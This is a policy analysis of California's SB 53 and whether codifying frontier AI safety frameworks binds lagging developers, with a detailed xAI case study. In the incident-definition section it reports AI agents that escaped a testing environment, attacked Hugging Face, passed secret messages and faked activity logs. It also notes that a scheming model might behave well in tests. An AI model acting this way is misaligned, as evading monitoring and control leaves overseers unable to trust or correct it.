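# Do laws that codify leading AI developers' safety practices constrain the laggards?

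## The argument and how it can be tested

Policymakers use the term "frontier developers" for the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. From 2023 on, many of them voluntarily wrote and published rules for how they would handle severe risks, such as a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. In 2025, California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which has required the largest developers to publish and follow such rules since January 1, 2026, and the European Union issued a Code of Practice with similar demands. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks modelled on California's.

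Codification means turning an existing voluntary practice into a legal duty. The companies with the best practices already comply, more or less, on the day the law passes, so any effect must come in one of two ways. The law could make laggards, the developers that lacked the practice or followed it clearly less well, adopt or improve it. Or it could keep leaders, the developers that already had the practice, from giving it up.

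### Voluntary frameworks, 2023 to 2025

The voluntary regime relies on two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it will assess its models for severe risks and respond to those risks. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes its training, testing and limitations.

Most frameworks use what the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests for it, and promises a response if the tests find it. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use a chemical or biological weapon, the company will tighten its security, restrict how it deploys the model and monitor use in real time.

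The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so. The rest faced no consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories with no published framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

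All twelve documents describe safeguards for deployed models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. xAI's framework had no halting conditions, no testing schedule, and no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all three.

### The case for codifying them

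The California Legislature made the argument in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said in a press release on the California State Senate website that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Tran (2025) writes in *Governing Frontier AI* that the law formalizes what a few developers such as Anthropic already did, and compels transparency from labs that had not followed best practice, such as xAI.

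Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, and wrote that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches, but not Meta or xAI. It also argued that a law matters for companies that already have these practices, because without one, labs with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. In December, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that once the law formalizes these commitments, they "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models get more capable or competition intensifies.

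Anthropic is an interested party. It had already paid most of the costs of compliance, so it benefits from a law that imposes them on rivals, whether or not the law makes anyone safer. The rivals' lobbying might be better evidence that the law constrains companies to some degree. Tran reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill, warning of duplicative reporting and stifled innovation. A company that already does everything a bill demands, and plans to continue, has less reason to fight it. But Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* gives a conflicting account, in which OpenAI and Google did not oppose the law and mainly wanted federal rules to override a patchwork of state ones.

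Some critics think SB 53 demands too little. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) accepts it as a first step but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". Others worry about timing. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that because AI changes so fast, an early law may entrench policies that don't work, while a late one leaves society exposed in the meantime.

### Three claims

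The case for codification bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Most arguments for these laws claim that laggards will behave differently. But a legal minimum constrains only developers that would otherwise fall below it. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that SB 53 doesn't specify which standards or methods a company's safety framework must contain. The law requires a company to follow whatever it has written, so a laggard can plausibly comply by publishing a framework that commits it to little and keeping to it. The threat of penalties for breaking detailed promises could even lead developers to make vaguer ones.

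Another claim is that leaders will not backslide, meaning that they will not weaken or drop a safety practice they once held. This is hard to test because success means that something doesn't happen. Still, the temptation to backslide seems real. Google DeepMind's framework provides an example from before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues compared its second and third versions and found that the company had replaced the names of three internal oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" and added a provision that lets it weigh a model's risk against the risk that competitors' models already pose.

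Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured the same thing across the industry, tracing each commitment through twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. When an existing commitment changed in substance, it became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document 75% of the time. That figure excludes 173 newly added commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up a little under half of all changes. In describing their revisions, developers failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no other human coded the documents independently.

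SB 53 does not forbid any of this. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The word "quietly" in Anthropic's December statement is therefore important, because the law makes a retreat more visible but does not prevent it. Anthropic also split its commitments between a new Frontier Compliance Framework, which serves to satisfy SB 53, and its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go beyond what the law requires. If that division holds, a leading developer can presumably drop practices that exceed the legal minimum as easily as before.

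The remaining claim is that codification does not cause lock-in, where a codified practice remains the standard after better practice is known or needed. Anthropic wanted a law that would not "lock in specific technical approaches", and had asked in September for regulators to have the power to update the rules. SB 53 avoids the most direct kind of lock-in because it prescribes no particular tests or safeguards. Lock-in could still occur less directly, if companies, courts and the public come to treat the legal minimum as enough.

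These claims conflict. A detailed rule ("test every model for these capabilities, by this method, before release") would constrain laggards and hold leaders to their current practices, but it would also go out of date soonest. A loose rule stays current longer because it requires so little. Anyone who thinks SB 53 does all three things at once has to explain how it avoids this tradeoff.

### Disclosure and conduct

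A law can constrain what a developer discloses, by leading it to publish test results it would have kept to itself. It can also constrain what the developer does, by leading it to run a test it would have skipped or delay a release it would have gone ahead with. Safety comes from conduct, as the Legislature more or less acknowledged. It declared in the AGORA text that it intended to create more transparency but that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

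Most of SB 53's duties concern disclosure. For example, a developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the act sets no minimum amount of outside testing. The act reaches conduct by requiring developers to comply with their own published frameworks. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* highlighted this requirement while the bill was still pending. Brookings writes that much of the law codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow". If some of those claims were false, the duty to comply could constrain even a company whose disclosures looked exemplary.

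Disclosure may also change conduct indirectly. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on someone reading the documents and the company caring about the criticism. A laggard that starts publishing system cards is disclosing more, but showing that it has also become more careful requires further evidence.

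### Who led and who lagged before the law

The most detailed baseline for judging whether laggards moved is the December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (security and safeguards) and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it addresses in an exemplary way. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The table gives their results for the five developers they regard as leading in model capabilities. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get by adopting, for each criterion, the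 best provision in any of the twelve frameworks.

| | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
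| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly ahead, and xAI's 5% for treatment is the weakest figure among the five. But the ranking doesn't divide neatly into careful and careless labs. Google DeepMind, which Anthropic counted among the companies with good practices, is a point below Meta and has the lowest governance score of the five. Meta and xAI had the best scores of all twelve companies for risk modelling, which means working out concretely how a model could lead to harm. Because a company can lead on one practice and lag on another, it only makes sense to call it a laggard on a particular practice.

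All five companies had published a framework before SB 53 took effect. The law's main requirement, to have one, therefore changed little for the best-known American developers, although its list of required topics could still force additions. Any gap the law would close among them was in the content of the frameworks, in system cards, and in whether the companies kept their commitments.

The scores also bear on lock-in. The best framework in the industry earned about a third of the available marks, though Stelling and colleagues deliberately set the benchmark above current practice. SB 53 doesn't require companies to match the best that any peer has already written down on each criterion, which would have tripled the median score from 18% to 54%.

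The assessment has limits as a baseline, most of which it acknowledges. It scored documents rather than behaviour, and the two can differ. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The assessment also gave credit for the presence of a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. SaferAI itself helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Other raters, who also count research and system cards, rank the middle of the table differently; the AI Safety Index, for example, puts Google DeepMind above Meta.

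### Five tests

If a laggard improves after a law like SB 53 takes effect, that doesn't by itself show that the law was binding, meaning that it made the developer act differently than it otherwise would have. Five questions help to assess whether the law was binding.

1. Is the developer covered? SB 53 reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the computing line, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones. A law cannot bind a laggard it doesn't reach.

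2. Did the developer lack the practice beforehand? If it was already publishing full system cards, its continued publication is compliance without any visible effect. For a leader, the equivalent question is whether there were signs that it was about to retreat.

3. Did its practice change after the law? "After" should start from the signing in September 2025 and not only from January 2026, because companies prepare. Zhu dates Anthropic's compliance framework to December 19, 2025 and a new xAI framework to December 30, two days before the law took effect. The effects of both the Californian and the European rules were still unclear shortly afterwards: in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it "too early to assess in detail" how such requirements would affect risk management or actual harm.

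4. Could something else explain the change? The EU's Code of Practice arrived at about the same time and covers several of the same companies. More capable models also give developers their own reasons for caution, and bad publicity gives them others. Simple before-and-after comparisons don't get far here. Zhu found that developers' accounts failed to identify 60% of material changes clearly in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in those completed after. That is no sign of improvement, but it rests on eight revisions in total, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion from it.

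5. What follows a breach? Under SB 53 California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the full set of duties. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. Legislators also removed a requirement for third-party audits before the bill passed, as Singer and Phillips-Robins report, so the state will often depend on the developer's own publications, or on an employee willing to come forward, to learn that a breach has happened at all.

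## SB 53 and the practices it made compulsory

SB 53 is formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and its emphasis on transparency was deliberate. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener, SB 1047, and then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. SB 53 adopts some of their recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and lists the amendments that narrowed it before it passed. ARI quotes even Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

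### Whom the act covers

AGORA's copy of the enacted text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so Google DeepMind qualifies through Alphabet's revenue, regardless of its own.

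Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish a short report with each model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. But the section on civil penalties covers only large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

Earlier drafts set the revenue threshold at $100 million and the maximum penalty at $10 million, so summaries based on them can give the wrong figures.

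### The six duties

The table sets each duty against the position before the act.

| Duty | Who must comply | Before the act | New even for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had one, of very uneven quality | A legal duty to follow it, ten compulsory topics, and a public justification for changes |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk assessments | Major developers published system cards of varying depth; xAI released Grok 4 without one | A legal deadline: the report must appear by the time of release |
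| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | The state had no channel for receiving them | Regular confidential reports to a state agency |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | The state had no channel for these either | Deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers; large ones must add an anonymous channel | State law already protected employees who reported violations of law | Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
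| Ban on materially false statements | All frontier developers; for large ones it also covers statements about their frameworks | General law on unfair business practices already applied | A specific ban covering catastrophic risk |

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the developer uses, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. For the leading developers, the new part was the legal duty to follow their own frameworks.

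The list doesn't include conditions for halting development, so a developer that lacked them in METR's review, such as xAI, can comply without adding any.

The requirement to publish transparency reports changed less for the leaders, because a system card with the required contents satisfies it. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that existing model cards varied widely in depth, which could make some models look safer than others when they weren't. The act only partly addresses this, because it encourages developers to match the industry's best practice but doesn't require them to.

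The duty on internal use goes further beyond what leaders already did. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a system card published at release comes too late to warn anyone about that period. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The act sets no standard for how thorough these assessments must be. An earlier draft would have made this information public, but the final act keeps it confidential and exempts it from public-records requests, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the assessments are.

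### What counts as an incident

The act's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
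- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to METR's investigation, agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Yet at a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

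The office's conclusion seems right for the parts of the definition that depend on death, injury or a billion dollars in damage. The part about deception is harder to dismiss, because faking logs looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test designed to elicit deception. The conclusion would then have to rest on the remaining condition, that the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and that is largely a matter of judgement.

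OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway and let outside investigators in, although on restrictive terms. In the first prominent case to test the reporting duty, a leader voluntarily disclosed more than the law required. A laggard in the same position could presumably have stayed silent.

### Whistleblowers and false statements

California already protected employees who reported violations of the law, but a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. SB 53 extends the protection to employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may report the danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

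Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on the older law, and an amendment removed contractors from the act's protection.

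SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their catastrophic risks and how they manage them, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since silence is safer than even a defensible claim. Someone replied that companies can't stay silent, because the act requires them to publish frameworks and risk assessments. The first reader answered that the incentive remains for interviews and blog posts, which the act doesn't require. That seems correct, but the good-faith exemption probably keeps the effect small.

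### A duty to describe an approach

SB 53's central requirement is that a framework describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read this as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, without having to meet a particular standard. Developers choose their own thresholds, and the act does not specify how dangerous a model may be before its developer must hold it back, or which safeguards it must have. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) noted in November that California still had no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

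The act sets some minimum for what a framework must contain. It defines a framework as documented technical and organisational protocols, and publishing a document that doesn't comply is a violation, so a page of slogans would probably fail. How much more a company must write is unsettled. This also affects the transparency report, which covers the assessments the developer conducted under its framework and the steps it took to fulfil the framework, so a developer that promises few assessments has few to summarise.

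Lawmakers chose not to prescribe safeguards. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the act's logic as "trust but verify", a phrase from the expert report that Newsom commissioned. Companies hold most of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The evidence then informs later policy. On this view, prescribing safeguards in 2025 would have been guesswork, and SB 53 should be judged partly by what lawmakers learn from it.

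Developers can change their frameworks easily for the same reason. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It needs no one's approval, and the act sets no test for whether a justification is adequate. The act also doesn't require advance notice, so a developer could apparently weaken its framework, release a model under the weaker rules, and publish the change a few weeks later. The act doesn't specify whether the old or the new version binds the developer in the meantime.

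### Two developers that behave identically

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are both large enough to face every duty in the act. Alder says in its framework that an outside laboratory will test each new model for three weeks before release. If a model more than doubles novices' scores on a test of biological-weapons planning, Alder says it won't release the model until its safeguards have withstood 100 hours of attack by experts. Birch says in its framework that it assesses biological risk by methods suited to the model, involves third parties where they would add value, and applies safeguards in proportion to the risk.

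Both companies finish a model in the same week, with a competitor's launch approaching, so both skip the outside laboratory and spend five days testing the model themselves. In each case, novices' scores rise by a factor of 2.3. Both companies add a filter, have experts attack it for 20 hours, and release the model with a system card that truthfully reports all of this.

Alder is in breach because it promised an outside test that never happened and released a model it had promised to hold back. If each broken promise is a separate violation, the Attorney General can seek up to $2 million. Birch's model poses the same risk to the public as Alder's, but Birch has a good case that it complied. It judged five days of in-house testing suitable, saw no value in using a third party, and considered a filter proportionate.

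Alder could also have avoided the breach, without running any extra tests, by adopting Birch's wording before the release and publishing the change with a justification within 30 days. The act therefore penalises a developer for breaking a promise that it hasn't yet withdrawn, so Alder's safest legal course is to promise less next time.

A case similar to Alder's has already come up. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publish. An earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also relied on OpenAI's own commitments, and a developer that had never made such commitments would be harder to accuse.

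It is less clear how strongly this pushes developers towards vagueness. The fine is too small to matter much to a company of this size, so it is only a weak reason to keep precise promises or to avoid making them. Lawyers' caution and the fear of an embarrassing lawsuit are more likely causes of vague wording.

### What publication adds

Defenders of the act can reply that Birch still faces scrutiny because its framework is public. ARI, although critical of the law, accepts that publication lets the public and independent experts criticise what companies do. A researcher with job offers from both companies can compare their frameworks, and so can a bank deciding whose model to buy. SaferAI's ratings, which marked down phrases like Birch's, were possible only because companies had published their frameworks.

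California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that vague language offers less protection in court than the example implies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which concerns the attack on Hugging Face, cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Those assurances are too broad to be precise commitments in a safety framework, but the state is using them as evidence that the company misled people. SB 53 expressly leaves such duties under other laws in place, so Birch's general claims about suitable methods could still get it into legal trouble, though probably only after something had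 gone wrong.

Later legislators can also use the published documents. In November 2026 a report for the governor recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement is some evidence that California will raise its requirements. But it cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments and didn't mention weak frameworks, so it is little evidence that reading company documents was the reason.

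The reply works best against a developer that tests its models and then excuses the results, because anyone can read those results. It is weaker against a developer that hardly tests at all, which is closer to the situation of a typical laggard. If Birch had skipped the novice test, its system card would have contained no alarming number, and critics could only have pointed to the missing test.

### The size of the fine

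Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the smallest company subject to the penalty, and about ten minutes' revenue for one that takes in $50 billion.

The vetoed SB 1047 tied penalties to the cost of training the model, while SB 53's cap is the same regardless of the size of the model or company. Under SB 1047, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offence would have started at roughly $10 million and grown as models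 became more expensive to train.

The act sets fines "per violation" but doesn't say whether a developer that ignores its framework for a month has committed one violation or thirty. Even with a high count, delaying a major release could easily cost a leading developer more than the fine. If SB 53 deters anyone, it is likely to be through the publicity and demands for internal documents that come with a lawsuit.

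### Implementation so far

The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* in November 2026 to guide California's implementation of the act. In it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues treat three basic questions as still open: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They expect the state's early decisions to shape how it manages these risks for years. For laggards, the required level of detail probably matters most. The act will mostly add paperwork if the state accepts frameworks like Birch's, but it would require a good deal more, with no change to its text, if the state treats a framework without usable thresholds as non-compliant.

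They also argue that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They still consider SB 53 a critical first step. Some of the people involved now have a stake in the outcome. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

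Verification looks like the weaker half of "trust but verify". As ARI pointed out in 2025, the act provides no systematic way to check compliance. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security if they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years, but the act creates no routine official inspection of that version. Mission Local reported that at the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that had analysed the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

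The state has been more active since the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said his department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026) reported that he sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16.

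The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The company allegedly answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If these claims are accurate, the state had trouble getting information from a leading developer even during a formal investigation, and an unfamiliar laggard with a thin framework would be even harder to check. The act's first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, both anonymised, are not due until January 2027.

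## xAI before and after the law

If California's SB 53 constrains laggards, the effect should be easiest to see at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models and now also calls itself SpaceXAI. xAI scored lowest of the five leading developers in SaferAI's assessment, with 5% for its safeguards. It has since published two new versions of its safety framework, one written for SB 53 and the other modelled on the EU's Code of Practice, so comparing them can roughly separate the law's influence from the code's.

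### A late framework and a late model card

xAI drafted a framework in early 2025 but never put the draft into force. It promised an updated version within three months and took about six, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique by a watchdog project that tracks the leading developers. The draft had included example limits on scores in tests of dangerous capabilities. By August, xAI's newest model was well above the example limits for hacking, and the finished framework had no limits of that kind. AI Lab Watch suggested that xAI might have concluded that these tests could no longer show a model to be safe.

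That model was Grok 4, released in July 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that it came without a system card, although Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI. AI Lab Watch found that it launched with no meaningful safeguards. xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on August 20, more than a month after the release and on the same day as the finished framework.

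The card left doubts about the safeguards. xAI claimed that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries, even when users tried to trick it. About a week later the model still complied when AI Lab Watch asked for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent, though it soon stopped. Within two days of publishing the card, xAI also deleted a paragraph about tests by the UK AI Security Institute, without announcing the change or updating the date. According to the deleted paragraph, Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as could other deployed frontier models.

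The framework that xAI (2025) published that day set two numeric limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model counts as lying if its answer contradicts the one it gives when asked neutrally.

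The MASK limit was xAI's only numeric limit for loss of control, and AI Lab Watch called it "very silly". A model that lies to sell zoo tickets is following instructions, so its lies are weak evidence of whether it would secretly pursue its own goals. A model that did have such goals might behave well in tests so that its developer would trust and deploy it. Even on a relevant test, a limit of 50% would be far too high. Grok 4, which xAI was already selling, scored 43%, according to a later model card, seven points below the limit.

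xAI soon broke its new policy anyway. In the week that Newsom signed SB 53, The Information reported that xAI had violated the policy's terms by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, shortly after publishing the policy. AI Lab Watch had found the violation, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the project, accused xAI of trying to break its policy quietly. That was legal in 2025, but it is the kind of conduct that SB 53 now prohibits.

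By then xAI had begun to publish model cards more regularly. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated September 19, ten days before the signing, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November. The pending bill may have encouraged this, but so may the bad publicity over Grok 4.

### Three frameworks compared

The table compares the August framework with the December version, by xAI (2025), and the June version, by xAI (2026).

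| | August 20, 2025 | December 30, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Malicious use and loss of control | The same two, now including SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Numeric limits | Under 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions answered; under 1 in 2 dishonesty on MASK | Both kept | None |
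| Named benchmarks | Six, including MASK | The same six | None |
| If a model exceeds a limit | No procedure; benefits may outweigh the risk a benchmark shows | The same, plus a review of test results and safeguards before deployment | xAI proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable; it may restrict access, add controls or repeat the assessment |
| Who decides on release | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
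| Internal use | No risk review | Review of catastrophic risks before extensive rollout | Covered by the rule on acceptable risk |
| Reporting incidents to authorities | xAI "may" notify them | xAI "may" notify them | xAI will report where the law requires it |

The December version is mostly the August text with additions for SB 53. xAI declared that it complied with the act and adopted the act's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, in place of its own, which had started at 100 deaths. It also put "risk owners", the staff responsible for particular risks, in charge of periodic audits of whether the company follows the framework. The August framework had promised that employees would be able to report violations anonymously, and in December xAI wrote that they already could.

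The most important addition is xAI's December commitment to review catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before using a model extensively inside the company. If xAI keeps this commitment, SB 53 may well have changed the company's conduct as well as its paperwork. Outsiders can't check whether xAI keeps it, because summaries of these assessments go to the state in confidence.

The June version is almost a new document. It takes its four risk areas and much of its vocabulary from the EU Code, of which xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI removed both numeric limits, the list of steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that Grok must not help with, and the names of the outside organisations that had helped draw up that list. xAI now promises to estimate each risk with "state-of-the-art" methods, compare it with a set of unpublished risk tiers, and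 allow a margin of safety.

In other respects the June version is stronger. It fills, at least on paper, two of the three gaps that METR found in xAI's framework in December 2025. xAI says it will not develop, release or use a model unless it judges the risks acceptable, and it promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, with smaller ones after events such as a serious incident. xAI still makes no clear commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

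xAI replaced weak but measurable promises with a firmer one that is hard to measure. Outsiders could check the old limits against published scores, although xAI reserved the right to release a model anyway if the expected benefits outweighed the risks. The new rule has no such exception, but xAI decides what is acceptable, using criteria it keeps private. SB 53 permits this change as long as xAI publishes a justification. It is unsettled how detailed a framework must be, including whether unpublished tiers satisfy the act's requirement to cover thresholds.

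There is little sign that xAI dropped the limits so it could release a particular model. Grok 4.5, released a week later, failed to refuse about 2% of dangerous biology questions and 3% of dangerous chemistry questions in xAI's tests, and its dishonesty rate was 0.67%. Those tests aren't identical to the old ones, and the newer version of MASK no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, but the model would probably have met the old limits easily. The drawback of removing the limits is that they no longer constrain future models.

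### The 2026 model reports

SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a new frontier model is released. xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. The dates for three of its 2026 models are as follows.

| Model | Release | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | No date in the card, but already public when xAI wrote it | April 7 |
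| Grok 4.5 | July 8 | July 14 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12 | August 12, revised August 17 |

Grok 4.5 is the clearest problem. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates its launch to July 8, and the news site Forkast reported that it shipped without a model card, system card or safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after the launch. Unless xAI had published the required information elsewhere, it missed the legal deadline, and the law had already been in effect for six months. The card also omits the release date and the list of supported languages, both of which a transparency report must include.

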